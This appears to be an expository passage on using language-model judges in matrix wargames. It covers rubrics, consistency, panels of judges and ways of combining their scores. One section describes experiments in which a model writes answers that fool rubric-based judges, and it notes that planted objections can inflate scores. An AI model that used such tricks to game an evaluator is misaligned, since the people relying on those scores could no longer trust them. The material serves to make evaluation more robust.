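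Even with clear criteria, one overall impression can drive all the scores. Psychologists call this the halo effect. Edward Thorndike noticed in 1920 that officers' ratings of their men's separate qualities matched too closely. Similarly, a model that rates the march as plausible overall might give it 3 on every criterion. The four scores then reflect only one judgement, and the weights make no difference because the scores are all the same. A designer can check for this by changing one fact, such as giving the army its wagons back, and seeing whether only the score for means goes up.

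Scoring each criterion in a separate request should weaken the halo effect, since the judge's other scores aren't in the prompt, but it costs more. To avoid making 15 requests per argument, Dhole and colleagues put the definitions of all 15 dimensions of argument quality into one prompt. In one version, they averaged the scores over three different orders of the dimensions.

Roy and colleagues estimated how many independent ways the scores on a rubric varied. One rubric with 20 criteria had about 15 and another had 10, so the criteria were not simply copies of each other. But random noise also makes scores look independent, so a high number is evidence of distinct criteria only if the scores are also stable.

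Longer scales bring false precision. The rubric above describes three levels per criterion, which a judge can probably tell apart. On a hundred-point scale, nobody can describe the difference between 71 and 74, and GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in most pairs. The answer format can also affect scores. Möller and Ostermann (2026) found that models from three open families (Gemma-3, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3) gave systematically different scores when they had to answer "true" or "false" instead of choosing a number from one to five.

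A judge can also use a scale consistently but set the boundaries between scores differently from people, so that it gives a 3 where a human marker would give a 2. *RULERS* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) lists this as one of three recurrent problems with rubrics. The others are that small changes to the prompt alter how the model applies the rubric, and that the model's stated reasons cite no evidence that anyone could check. The paper's system fixes the rubric in advance and ties scores to evidence. In a matrix game, the judge could quote the line of the briefing behind each score for "fit with known facts".

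The last problem is that a rubric can omit something important. The four criteria above don't mention timing, so a judge following them literally might pass a march that would reach Madrid a week after the battle. The LessWrong post *not all judges are equal the letter vs the spirit* describes a judge that identified a failure, reasoned about it correctly and still passed the case because its guidelines didn't cover it. Adding criteria only helps with omissions that someone has thought of. Dhole and colleagues also tried a judge with 20 criteria written for the particular question, which should catch more, but then the judge no longer applies the same standard to different arguments. A simpler safeguard is to have the judge report anything important that the rubric doesn't cover, and let a person decide.

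### Consistency and agreement with people

Roy and colleagues at Amazon compared rubrics from six sources, including their own, on four collections of paired chatbot answers. People had marked the better answer in three of the collections, and an AI model had done so in the fourth, UltraFeedback. Most of the methods derive their criteria from these choices, but one, AgentEval, derives them from a description of the task. The table gives averages over the four collections. The last column covers deliberate attempts to fool the judge.

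| Rubric | Number of criteria | Agreement between three judges (alpha) | Outcomes changed on a rerun | Raters' choices predicted | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse CAI | 2.8 | 0.56 | 37.8% | 67.5% | 51.7% |
| Auto-Rubric | 20 | 0.32 | 13.9% | 68.7% | 29.7% |
| AutoRule | 26.2 | 0.51 | 25.9% | 68.2% | 50.2% |
| CritiQ | 5.8 | 0.36 | 34.6% | 68.1% | 43.9% |
| AgentEval | 4 | 0.58 | 28.1% | 68.2% | 33.0% |
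| PReMISE, first version | 20 | 0.53 | 26.3% | 65.0% | 46.4% |
| PReMISE, criteria reselected | 20 | 0.50 | 24.1% | 68.6% | 43.2% |
| PReMISE, reworded against attacks | 18 | 0.52 | 27.4% | 64.9% | 36.0% |

The choice of rubric affected consistency much more than agreement with the raters. The share of outcomes that changed on a rerun was nearly three times as high with the worst rubric as with the best, while the share of raters' choices predicted differed by less than four percentage points.

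A judge that is consistent with itself also doesn't necessarily agree with other judges. With Auto-Rubric, individual judges repeated their own judgements most consistently, but different judges agreed with each other least. In the collection where Roy and colleagues checked, only 3 per cent of Auto-Rubric's criteria applied to a typical prompt. Each judge may therefore have relied on its own preferences, which are stable within a model but differ between models.

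The first PReMISE rubric predicted the raters' choices less well than any of the older methods because the software tended to pick criteria on which the two answers often differed, such as length, without checking which answer the raters preferred. Raters might prefer the longer answer only about half the time. When Roy and colleagues kept only the criteria on which the preferred answer usually scored higher, the rubric predicted 68.6 per cent of choices instead of 65.0, which brought it level with the older methods.

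A rubric can also make a judge's predictions worse. Qwen3-32B, the smallest of the three judges in the prediction test, predicted the raters' choices less well with the reselected PReMISE rubric than without one. Roy and colleagues suggest that a judge needs a certain capacity to use a rubric.

The same experiment tested whether breaking the judgement into parts helps. In one version the judge read the whole rubric and picked the better answer, and in the other it scored every criterion first. Averaged over seven rubrics, scoring the criteria first raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points for Qwen3-32B, the weakest judge, and by 0.2 for DeepSeek-V3, but lowered it by 0.6 for Kimi K2.5, the most accurate. The experiment used pairs of chatbot answers, so the effect may differ for other material.

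Huynh, Shelby and Gomez (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, studied edits to rubrics for marking essays and for checking whether answers follow instructions. Representative examples and more context raised agreement between people and models. More complex rubrics and conservative ways of combining the scores tended to lower it. This is a reason for caution about using the lowest criterion score as the overall score, even where that seems sensible, as with a march without supplies. People and models both used the edited rubrics, so agreement could have risen because people's scores moved towards the models' scores.

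*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes 21 automatic judges that MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, uses to look for unsafe or poor output. Its staff softened the rubrics, chose a model for each judge separately and required repeated runs to agree before flagging anything. The share of flags that pointed to a real failure rose from 0.6 to 49 per cent, and the judges still caught all the worst failures in a test set. Because the company made all three changes, we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the softer rubrics.

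A single overall score is little help to a designer who wants to know which criterion is causing trouble. Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) built a test, *MCJudgeBench*, in which the judge answers "yes", "partial" or "no" for each requirement in a list. The test measures correctness and inconsistency separately, so it can distinguish a judge that is consistently wrong about one requirement from one whose answers vary.

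### Writing to the rubric

Players who know the rubric will tailor their writing to it. To measure how serious this problem can be, Roy and colleagues had a model write answers designed to score highly on a criterion while defeating its purpose. They made 500 attempts on each criterion. An attempt succeeded if the judge gave the answer at least 7 out of 10 and a second model, which couldn't see the score, confirmed that the answer defeated the criterion's purpose.

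Attacks succeeded 46.4 per cent of the time against the first PReMISE rubric and 33 per cent of the time against AgentEval's four broader criteria. AgentEval's three judges also agreed slightly more. Roy and colleagues think that specific criteria give an attacker a more precise target. They had a model reword the PReMISE criteria, with edits such as listing things not to reward, capping the score when something essential is missing, or describing visible behaviour instead of an abstract quality. The success rate fell to 36.0 per cent, and agreement between judges barely changed.

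The exact rates are uncertain because people agreed with the second model on only 72.7 per cent of the cheats it confirmed. Another attacker might also succeed more often. But the rubric for Madrid has an obvious weakness of this kind. A player could raise a feeble objection, answer it at length and hope for full marks on the fourth criterion. Telling the judge to ignore objections that only the player has raised would prevent this.

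### One rule at a time or all at once

Long rubrics have another problem, which Liao and colleagues call multi-rule inconsistency. They gave judges an AI system's reply to a user and asked whether it broke any rule. The full set had 57 rules from the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models. The judges also checked rules one at a time. A consistent judge would follow a simple principle:

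the reply breaks the rule set if, and only if, it breaks at least one rule in it

In one case, a parent asked whether a 10-year-old could take melatonin for sleep. The reply called it generally safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks, but did not encourage the parent to consult a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that the reply broke the rule against giving regulated advice when it was given only that rule, but found no violation when it was given all 57 rules at once.

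Every model tested became more inconsistent as the rule set grew, and when a model was inconsistent, it was almost always more lenient with the full set. A game designer who adds ten more conditions to a prompt may therefore make the judge apply the existing ones less strictly.

Some of this gap would appear even if the long prompt did no harm. Suppose a judge wrongly reports a violation in 1 per cent of single-rule checks, and these errors are independent. Over 57 checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁵⁷, or about 44 per cent. With four rules it is 4 per cent. The single-rule verdicts are therefore not automatically right, and we would expect noise to account for part of the gap's growth as rules are added.

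False alarms can't explain all the cases, though. One reply told a user that their family would be better off if the user died. Olmo-3-32B, an open model, flagged the reply for breaking the rule against encouraging self-harm when it checked that rule alone, but cleared the reply when it was given all 57 rules.

Prompts that made the judges reason in a structured way did not reliably improve consistency, and the Olmo case suggests why. When given the full set of rules, the judge cited the self-harm rule by number but read it more leniently than when given that rule alone, and decided that the reply was cautious. A prompt that walks the judge through the list would not necessarily have helped, because the judge had already considered the rule.

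Training a judge for the task and rewriting the rules more clearly each improved consistency. Liao and colleagues suspect that current training contributes to the problem, because developers typically reward models for following rules one at a time, without scoring them on the whole set. Someone running a matrix game can't usually retrain the judge, but can keep the rubric short, clarify any rule that gets different verdicts when checked alone and as part of the list, and use separate requests to check the few conditions that would make an action fail.

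### Scoring a debate from its network of attacks

*GRASP* (Misra, Orvieto and colleagues, 2026) breaks up the judgement of a whole debate, whereas a rubric breaks up the judgement of one argument. The judge scores how strongly each argument attacks each of the others, from 0 to 1, and never says which argument is best. A formula then calculates each argument's strength from the network of attacks. In this network, the effect of a reply spreads to everything connected with it, whereas the earlier method scores each challenge together with its reply, independently of other exchanges.

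Every argument starts with a strength of 1. The software then updates the strength of each argument *j*:

new strength of *j* = (1 + β × total defence of *j*) / (1 + α × total attack on *j*)

The software calculates the total attack on *j* by multiplying each attacker's strength by the force of its attack and adding up the results. It calculates the total defence the same way. An argument defends *j* by attacking one of *j*'s attackers, and the force of the defence is the product of the forces of the two attacks. α and β control how much attack and defence count, and Misra and colleagues set them to 1 and 0.6 respectively. The software repeats the update until the strengths settle, moving each strength only 90 per cent of the way to its new value each time. This steadies the process without changing where it settles.

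Take three arguments about the march to Madrid:

- **March:** the army can reach Madrid.
- **Tired:** the troops are exhausted after the battle. This attacks March with a force of 0.8.
- **Rested:** the troops have had two days' rest. This attacks Tired with a force of 0.5, and so defends March with a force of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

Nothing attacks or defends Rested, so it stays at 1. Tired falls to 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67. In the first round March becomes (1 + 0.6 × 0.4)/(1 + 0.8 × 1) = 1.24/1.8, or 0.69. In the second round Tired is weaker, so March rises to 1.24/(1 + 0.8 × 0.67), or 0.81, and stays there. Without the reply about rest, March would have ended at 0.56 and Tired at 1, so the reply reverses their order.

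Under this formula, if the reply had completely refuted the objection, with a force of 1, March would have ended at 1.06, higher than if nobody had attacked it. This is because the reply counts twice, once by weakening the objection and once as a bonus for March. As with the rubric, a player could exploit this by planting an objection and then refuting it. Setting β to zero would remove the bonus, leaving March at 0.71.

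Misra and colleagues prove that the strengths always converge to a single solution if α and β are small enough. The limit for α is 1/(4F), where F is the largest total force of attack on any argument, which gives 0.31 in this example. They use a much higher α because the proof covers the worst case, and the strengths still converged here.

### Do judges agree more?

To test GRASP, Misra and colleagues generated 7,000 arguments for 300 debates on 50 motions. Some debates were pools of 40 separate arguments, and others were ten-turn exchanges of 20 arguments. The judges were six models, most from late 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. The table compares pairs of judges under three methods.

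| Method | Pairs of arguments in opposite order, pools | Pairs in opposite order, exchanges | Shared top three, pools | Shared top three, exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct ranking | 33% | 35% | 39% | 41% |
| Direct ranking, with a definition of a well-defended argument | 30% | 47% | 21% | 25% |
| GRASP | 19% | 19% | 51% | 49% |

GRASP cut the judges' disagreement over how to rank the arguments by almost half. In a debate about police searches, judges who ranked the arguments directly placed one argument for requiring warrants anywhere from 5th to 20th. Under GRASP, five judges' scores put it first and the sixth's put it second. If the game needs a winner, though, agreement about the top arguments is what matters, and across all the debates two judges still shared only about half of their top three.

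Telling the judges what to look for did not work as well as the formula. In the exchanges, it made them disagree on 47 per cent of pairs, close to the 50 per cent expected from random rankings.

The network's own contribution is less clear. A direct ranking uses a single answer from the judge, while GRASP uses 380 attack scores for 20 arguments and 1,560 for 40. Combining that many scores with almost any formula would cancel out a good deal of noise. The main comparison doesn't include a simpler method, such as adding up the attacks on each argument, which would show how much spreading attack and defence through the network adds.

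More agreement also doesn't mean better rulings. GRASP's scores did not correlate with people's ratings of how convincing the arguments were. Misra and colleagues regard this as a sign that GRASP instead measures how well an argument withstands the attacks actually made on it. That is reasonable to measure, but they have little human evidence that GRASP measures it, and it is quite different from plausibility. An invented fact that nobody challenges keeps its full strength of 1, and a strength of 0.81 does not mean an 81 per cent chance of reaching Madrid.

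### Who draws the network

The formula always gives the same answer for the same network, so any disagreement has to come from the attack scores. In the example, a judge who thought two days' rest hardly answered the objection might score that attack at 0.2. March would then end at 0.66 and Tired at 0.83, reversing their earlier order. The score still depends on whether two days is enough rest, which a referee would have argued about anyway.

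The judges' attack scores were fairly similar overall, with most correlations between 0.55 and 0.95, but the networks they produced were visibly different. In one exchange about breaking up technology monopolies, some judges found at least a slight attack in 95 to 98 per cent of ordered pairs, and others in 50 to 65 per cent. Each side had ten arguments, so only 200 of the 380 ordered pairs, or 53 per cent, contained arguments from opposing sides. The first group of judges must therefore have scored many arguments as attacking others on their own side. Two arguments for the same motion can conflict, but it is very unlikely that so many do.

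Much of the judgement has therefore moved to the step that draws the network, where it is easier to inspect. A player who loses under GRASP can point to the 0.2 and ask for a second opinion on that one reply, whereas a direct ranking gives them only the result to dispute. People can also check such scores against debates whose structure they already know. Misra and colleagues report that their scoring prompt recovered the links between points and counterpoints that people had written on a debate website. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) uses similar material in a harder test. It removes the labels for attack and support and presents the arguments as a plain dialogue, so the model has to work out the structure.

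A typical matrix-game action is small enough for a person to do this check in full. Three reasons, three objections and three replies make 72 ordered pairs, most of them unrelated, and a facilitator could remove the false attacks before the software computes anything.

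## Repeated scoring and panels of judges

A designer can try to make judgments more consistent by asking one model the same question several times, or by asking a panel of different models, and combining the answers. Both methods rely on errors cancelling out, but model judges make many errors that recur in every run or are shared by every model, and these don't cancel.

### What repetition removes

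Suppose an argument really has a 60 per cent chance of success. A judge's rulings on it average 70 per cent, with a standard deviation of 14 points, which is roughly how far a typical ruling falls from that average. The judge has a bias of 10 points, plus noise. If a referee averages *k* separate runs, the expected squared error is

bias² + (variance / *k*)

where the variance is the square of the standard deviation. Adding up *k* independent runs adds up their variances, and dividing the total by *k* divides its variance by *k*², which leaves one *k*th of the original. The bias is the same in every run, so it is the same in the average.

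With one run, the squared error is 100 + 196 = 296, so the typical error is about 17 points. Four runs reduce it to 12 points and a hundred runs to just over 10, but no number of runs will reduce it below 10.

A standard deviation of 14 points is realistic. With a bell-shaped spread, it would make two rulings on the same action differ by about 16 points on average, which is probably how much Claude Opus 5's free rulings differed in Epstein's experiment. Averaging *k* runs divides both this gap and the noise floor by the square root of *k*, so four runs should cut the noise floor from about 16 per cent to 8. Opus would need to average about 30 free rulings per action to match the 2.9 per cent it reached by adjusting the rulebook's figures.

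For a pass-or-fail verdict, the referee can take a majority vote. If a judge favours an argument in 70 per cent of its runs, the chance that at least three of five runs favour it is

(10 × 0.7³ × 0.3²) + (5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3) + 0.7⁵ = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.17 = 0.84

Two five-run majorities would disagree 27 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for two single runs. Voting does not make a judge more consistent if it passes an argument in exactly half its runs, because its majorities also split evenly. If the judge's more frequent verdict is wrong, voting reduces its accuracy from 30 per cent for a single run to 16 per cent for a five-run majority.

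### Twelve models mark 977 essays

*LLM Judges as Raters*, an audit from August 2026, measured how much repeated scoring can reduce the variation in judges' scores. Twelve models each marked the same 977 Portuguese essays three times, on the 0 to 1,000 scale of a Brazilian national exam. The researcher preregistered the hypotheses and the analysis, fixing them before collecting the data.

The judges differed widely in severity. On average, Llama 3.3 70B gave 30 points more than the human marks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 189 fewer, a range of 219 points. Yet all twelve judges correlated with the human marks at between 0.47 and 0.56, so someone choosing a judge by its correlation with people would not have seen these differences. Two trained people who marked a set of English essays gave averages that differed by about 1 per cent of the scale, while the models' averages covered 15 to 33 per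 cent of it.

| Source of the variation in scores | Share | Does rerunning the judge reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between essays and between topics | 60.2% | No, this is what the judge should measure |
| How severe the judge is overall | 16.7% | No |
| How the judge reacts to a particular topic or essay | 15.3% | No |
| Differences between runs | 7.8% | Yes |

The variances behind these shares imply that one run by a randomly chosen judge would typically fall about 98 points from the average that all such judges would give the essay. Averaging endless reruns of that judge would reduce the distance only to 88 points, but averaging one run from each of three different judges would reduce it to 57.

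That still isn't the distance from the right mark. Eleven of the twelve judges were more severe than the human markers, so the average of the whole panel would be nearly 90 points below the human marks. (The human marks came from websites that correct practice essays, so they are a reference point and not a perfect standard.)

Nine of the twelve judges met a common standard of repeatability with one run, and the other three needed two. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to zero removed between 38 and 100 per cent of the variation between runs, but it changed no judge's severity by more than 9 points. The best judge came closer to one trained marker than the other marker did on only one of the four sets of English essays. The paper concludes that repeating runs makes an estimate more precise but leaves it biased.

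Model updates are a further problem for anyone who averages runs collected over several weeks, because an average that spans a change in severity describes neither version. All five version changes in the audit shifted severity by more than chance would explain. Besides the two Claude Sonnet updates, Amazon's Nova Lite became 125 points more lenient, Llama became 71 points more severe, and Claude Opus became 19 points more severe. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions would usually have detected four of the five shifts, but detecting the Opus shift would have taken about 100 essays.

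### Five judges worth one and a half

Pat Verga and colleagues reported in 2024 that panels of smaller models from different developers outperformed a single large judge. The hope is that models from different developers make different mistakes.

How much a panel gains depends on how far its members' errors rise and fall together. Suppose each of *k* judges has errors with a standard deviation of *s*, and the errors of every pair of judges have a correlation of *r*. The variance of the judges' total is then made up of *k* variances of *s*² and *k*(*k* − 1) shared terms of *rs*². Dividing by *k*² gives

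variance of the mean = *s*²(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

If *s* is 10 points, *r* is 0.6 and there are five judges, the variance is 100 × 3.4 / 5 = 68, so the standard deviation falls only from 10 to 8.2. With five independent judges, it would fall to 4.5. With a hundred judges and the same correlation, it would fall only to 7.8.

Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *RoPoLL*, express the same result as an effective number of judges, *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Here it is 1.5, and it can never exceed 1/*r*, or about 1.7. The formula also assumes that the errors average out to zero over many arguments. If every judge scores every argument 20 points too high, the panel's scores are also 20 points too high, but the correlation is unaffected.

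In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), Apple's Guneet Kohli measured the correlation between the errors of nine judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 pairs of sentences that 100 people had labelled. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority label. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The first five judges accounted for 90 per cent of that effective number.

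The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0 per cent of the pairs, and its best member was right on 71.8 per cent. In three further tests, the best member beat the panel by between 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. This is consistent with the finding by Verga and colleagues, since a panel can beat its typical member without beating its best one. In a matrix game, nobody knows which member is the best.

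When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1 per cent of the time. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all make the same mistake. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

Some of these shared errors may be differences of interpretation. People often disagreed about the sentences, and the models called pairs contradictory too often, which could come from a stricter idea of contradiction. But even on the pairs where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. Kohli estimates that ten people are equivalent to between four and six independent judges.

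A majority vote can also do worse than a single judge when all the judges share a bias. In AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from the National University of Singapore, judges approved over 96 per cent of correct outputs but caught fewer than 25 per cent of wrong ones. If five such judges were independent and each caught 25 per cent of wrong outputs, a majority vote would catch only 10 per cent, because at least three judges would have to reject the same output.

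AICET proposes letting a minority of judges veto an output. If one objection were enough to reject an output, five independent judges would catch 76 per cent of the wrong outputs but would also reject up to 18 per cent of the correct ones. A veto could suit a yes-or-no check in a matrix game, such as whether the player has any ships, but it is a poor way to set odds.

### Families of judges in a debate competition

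Touché is a research competition on argumentation. In its 2025 debate task, systems replied to a simulated opponent, and other systems judged the replies by four standards: Quantity (saying enough but not too much), Quality (being truthful and well supported), Relation (being relevant) and Manner (being clear). In *DS@GT ARC at Touché*, Miyaguchi and Johnston (2026) analysed how six leading models from mid-2025 judged 4,000 replies.

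Agreement partly followed model family. The average correlation was 0.84 between the two Claude models' scores and 0.77 between the two GPT models' scores. But correlations across all six judges were also high on three of the standards, at roughly 0.65 to 0.91, so choosing one model from each developer would not have made the judges independent. Kohli similarly found that errors were only slightly more alike within a family than between families, and that the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

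The Touché figures are correlations between scores, but the formula above requires correlations between errors. Two excellent judges would give similar scores even if their errors were unrelated, because both would be responding to the quality of the replies.

Low correlation is also hard to interpret. Another team entered seven judges that all used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, with different prompts. Their scores correlated with those of the leading models at only 0.17 to 0.27, and Miyaguchi and Johnston suggest that they supply a less redundant signal. But the seven correlated about as weakly with each other, at 0.15 to 0.29, even though they all used the same model. Noise is a more likely explanation, since random scores would correlate even less.

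Agreement among the leading judges was a poor guide to whether they were right, especially on Quality. About 24 per cent of all the replies met the human annotators' standard for Quality, but only 15 to 18 per cent of the replies that a given model judge approved did, which is worse than picking replies at random.

In one debate, the system was supposed to rebut an opponent who argued that the Earth is round, but it supplied more evidence that the Earth is round. All six judges passed this reply on all four standards, although the annotators had failed it on every one.

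The prompt may be part of the cause. Judging Quality involves checking a reply against the evidence the system had retrieved, but the prompt, as published, has no place for that evidence. All six judges used this prompt, so none of them would have been able to make that check, and neither would a seventh judge given the same prompt. Designers of a matrix-game panel should therefore check what the judges' brief leaves out before they add models.

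### Discounting votes that come together

Amazon researchers have tried to correct for shared errors after collecting the judges' votes. Amazon Science's August 2026 article *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* begins with a case in which eight of ten judges label a passage relevant to a question and two label it irrelevant.

Suppose each judge is right 70 per cent of the time, relevant and irrelevant passages are equally common, and eight judges vote that a passage is relevant while two vote that it is not. If the judges are independent, the lead of six votes makes the odds (0.7/0.3)⁶, or about 161 to 1, that the passage is relevant. But if the eight always vote alike, they count as only one judge, so the vote is effectively one against two and the chance that the passage is relevant is only 30 per cent.

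Real judges fall somewhere between these extremes. The paper behind the article, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, estimates where they fall using an Ising model, which physicists devised to describe magnets. The model has one number for each judge, measuring how its votes depend on the true answer, and one for each pair of judges, measuring how often they vote together beyond what the true answer explains.

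The method needs no answer key. A program makes an initial estimate of the probability that each item's true answer is yes, uses these probabilities to estimate the numbers for the judges and pairs, uses those numbers to improve the probabilities, and repeats. The simpler version still produces a weighted vote but gives less weight to judges that duplicate each other.

Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that a method that treats votes as independent can keep making a fixed share of errors no matter how many judges are added, even if each judge is better than chance. In their example, the judges vote as a bloc on one kind of item, and the bloc is sometimes wrong. A vote count treats the bloc's agreement as overwhelming evidence, but a method that has learned when blocs form can use the presence of a bloc as evidence about the correct answer.

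They tested the idea with ten judges on three tasks. The table shows how often each method gave the right answer.

| Task | Equal votes | Votes weighted by estimated reliability | Better of the two Ising versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the passage relevant? | 80.4% | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| Is the comment toxic? | 69.5% | 69.4% | 79.2% |
| Is the summary correct? | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% |

The article reports a relative improvement of 9 to 14 per cent over weighted voting. That is about 7 to 10 percentage points, a large gain that requires no extra rulings. *From Many Voices to One* (2025), which also models influences that judges share, reports reducing the error of the combined scores by up to 25 per cent.

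Kohli is much more pessimistic. The stable weighting methods in that study recovered at most 11 per cent of the accuracy that the panel lost through shared errors. But those methods weighted each judge without modelling which judges err together. The one method that used the correlations between judges' errors recovered 21 per cent on one dataset and did worse than a plain majority vote on another. So the two sets of results don't contradict each other. The Amazon comparison also leaves out the best single judge, and in Kohli's study the best single judge beat the panels.

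The main obstacle to applying this work to a matrix game is the amount of data. Ten judges form 45 pairs, and the Amazon results come from 1,000 to 3,000 items of the same kind per task, while Epstein's games had 42 actions each. A game designer can still use Amazon Science's simpler advice to look at which judges cluster together and to choose new ones for their different errors rather than their brand. Four judges whose scores always move together could be reduced to two without much loss.

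### Mean or median

The mean uses all the information in the rulings, but outliers distort it as much on a panel of models as in a vote among players. With models, the outlier may be a technical failure. If four judges give the march to Madrid an average of 65 per cent, and the software can't read the fifth judge's reply and records it as zero, the mean falls to 52 per cent.

Acharya and colleagues found that judges produced unreadable output in 0.6 per cent of cases on one benchmark and 3.4 per cent on another, where the smallest judge failed a third of the time. They prove that adding judges cannot fully protect a panel's mean score from such failures, because a sufficiently extreme score can always shift it. The median remains reliable as long as more than half of the judges are sound.

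The paper's own method, RoPoLL, is for judges that give several scores at once, such as one for each criterion in a rubric. It treats each judge's set of scores as a point in space and finds the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' points. Taking the median of each criterion separately can miss a judge whose scores are each believable but make no sense together. A trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme scores and averages the rest, requires the designer to guess how many judges will fail.

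Most tests of RoPoLL used deliberately corrupted scores. When random extremes replaced 30 per cent of the scores, three small models combined in this way had a lower error than Mistral Large 3, which is about 18 times their combined size. With ordinary noise, the plain mean did best, as expected from theory. If the errors of five independent judges follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, their mean has a standard deviation of 4.5 and their median 5.4, so using the median instead of the mean loses as much precision as removing one and a half judges.

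When each judge gives only one number, the geometric median is the ordinary median, so RoPoLL adds nothing new to a matrix game unless the panel scores several criteria. The median is a sensible default for a panel of different models, since one of them may misread the brief altogether, but the mean is usually better for repeated runs of a single judge. In both cases, the software should detect unreadable answers and query the judge again instead of recording a zero.

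In games with dice, using the median odds also gives the same result as a majority vote on whether an action succeeds. This is always true if the number of judges is odd and each judge's odds are compared with the same roll.

### Combine the odds, not their parts

When each judge sets a difficulty and a modifier for the Long Game Project's 20-sided die, combining the two numbers separately across a panel can give odds that don't reflect the panel's view. The software should first convert each ruling into its implied probability, which is

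(21 − difficulty + modifier) / 20

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. Take four rulings on one action:

| Difficulty | Modifier | Roll needed | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | +3 | 11 | 0.50 |
| 11 | +3 | 8 | 0.65 |
| 17 | +9 | 8 | 0.65 |
| 12 | +6 | 6 | 0.75 |

The median of the implied probabilities is 0.65, so the action succeeds on a roll of 8 or more. But the median difficulty is 13 and the median modifier is 4.5, so using those medians the roll must be at least 8.5, which in practice means 9, and the chance of success is 0.60. A roll of 8 would succeed by the first method and fail by the second.

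The medians give the wrong probability because a judge that sets a high difficulty may also set a high modifier to compensate, and taking each median separately ignores that link. Means don't have this problem, apart from rounding and the limits at 0 and 1. The mean difficulty of 13.5 and mean modifier of 5.25 imply a probability of 0.64, the same as the mean of the four probabilities.

### How many runs, and when to report a split

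*The Coin Flip Judge?* estimated how many runs it takes for the majority verdict to match that of 50 runs. One run matched it 87 per cent of the time, three runs about 90 per cent and eleven runs 95 per cent. On the less stable half of the questions, it took 15 runs to reach 90 per cent, and even 50 runs did not reach 95 per cent. The figures come from two small, older models and 29 questions, but any judge will need very few repeat runs on clear cases and impractically many on close ones.

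It therefore makes sense to score in stages. The paper suggests 5 to 10 runs per item to find the borderline ones, then 20 to 50 runs for each of those.

In a matrix game, the die roll can help show which rulings need more runs. Suppose the judge's runs have a standard deviation of 14 points, and three runs average 70 per cent. The standard deviation of that average is 14/√3, or about 8 points. If the player has already rolled 30 on a hundred-sided die, the roll is so far below 70 that the action succeeds and more runs are unnecessary. If the roll was 66, it is only four points from the average. Reducing the standard deviation of the average to half that gap would take about 49 runs, and it is more honest to call the ruling too close to settle. The judge must not see the roll, and the designer should fix the stopping rule before the game. Otherwise a referee could keep rerunning the judge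 until the preferred outcome appeared.

The choice between running one model repeatedly and using several models depends on where the variation comes from. In the essay audit, differences between judges were several times larger than differences between runs, so adding models was more useful than adding runs. In Epstein's free judgement, rerunning one model changed almost as many outcomes as switching to another. This contrast may arise because the essay judges could write only 100 tokens, too few for much reasoning. A pilot with two models and two runs each on a few dozen arguments would show which case applies.

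A vote count can make a ruling look firmer than it is. A judge that is equally likely to choose either side will split five runs 3–2 in 62.5 per cent of cases and 4–1 in another 31 per cent, so neither split shows a preference. *The Coin Flip Judge?* recommends flagging an item as uncertain when more than 20 per cent of a long series of runs go against the majority.

Disagreement between models is also worth reporting. In Kohli's main test, the majority was right on 91 per cent of the items on which the panel was unanimous and on 63 per cent of the rest. The spread of Epstein's four-model panel did not help predict where the panel would depart from the rulebook, but that was a different question from Kohli's.

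The report should state whether one judge's runs disagreed with each other or different judges disagreed. In the first case, the judge is close to undecided, and the referee can use the average and say so. In the second case, an average may hide a dispute about a fact that the brief leaves open, such as whether a river is in flood. If the judges' written reasons reveal such a dispute, the facilitator can settle the fact, add it to the brief and ask the whole panel to rule again.

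## Whether model judges agree with people and with the facts

A facilitator can settle whether a river is in flood and ask the panel to rule again, but the panel's new odds may still be wrong. Checking them requires a standard from outside the panel.

### What a correct score would be

One way to define the correct score for the march to Madrid is as the share of all situations fitting the briefing in which the army arrives. In some of these situations it snows, and in others the enemy cavalry is slow to react. If the army arrives in 60 out of every 100, the correct score is 60 per cent. The score therefore depends on the briefing. If the briefing adds that the river is in flood, this rules out situations in which the army could wade across, so the score falls.

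Nobody can play out all these situations, and informed people will disagree about how common each one is. Researchers instead compare model judges with something they can observe: expert rulings, audience ratings, or the answers to settled questions.

### Experts as the standard

Agreement between a judge and an expert is hard to interpret without knowing how well experts agree with each other. Suppose each expert's score is the correct score plus a personal error, and the errors are unrelated and similar in size. If two experts' scores correlate at *r*, a judge that always gave the correct score would correlate with either expert at √*r*. If *r* is 0.64, this perfect judge would reach 0.8, and a judge that reached 0.7 would correlate better with the correct scores than a typical expert does.

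This reasoning treats whatever the experts agree on as correct. If they share a mistake, a judge that avoids it will look worse than one that repeats it.

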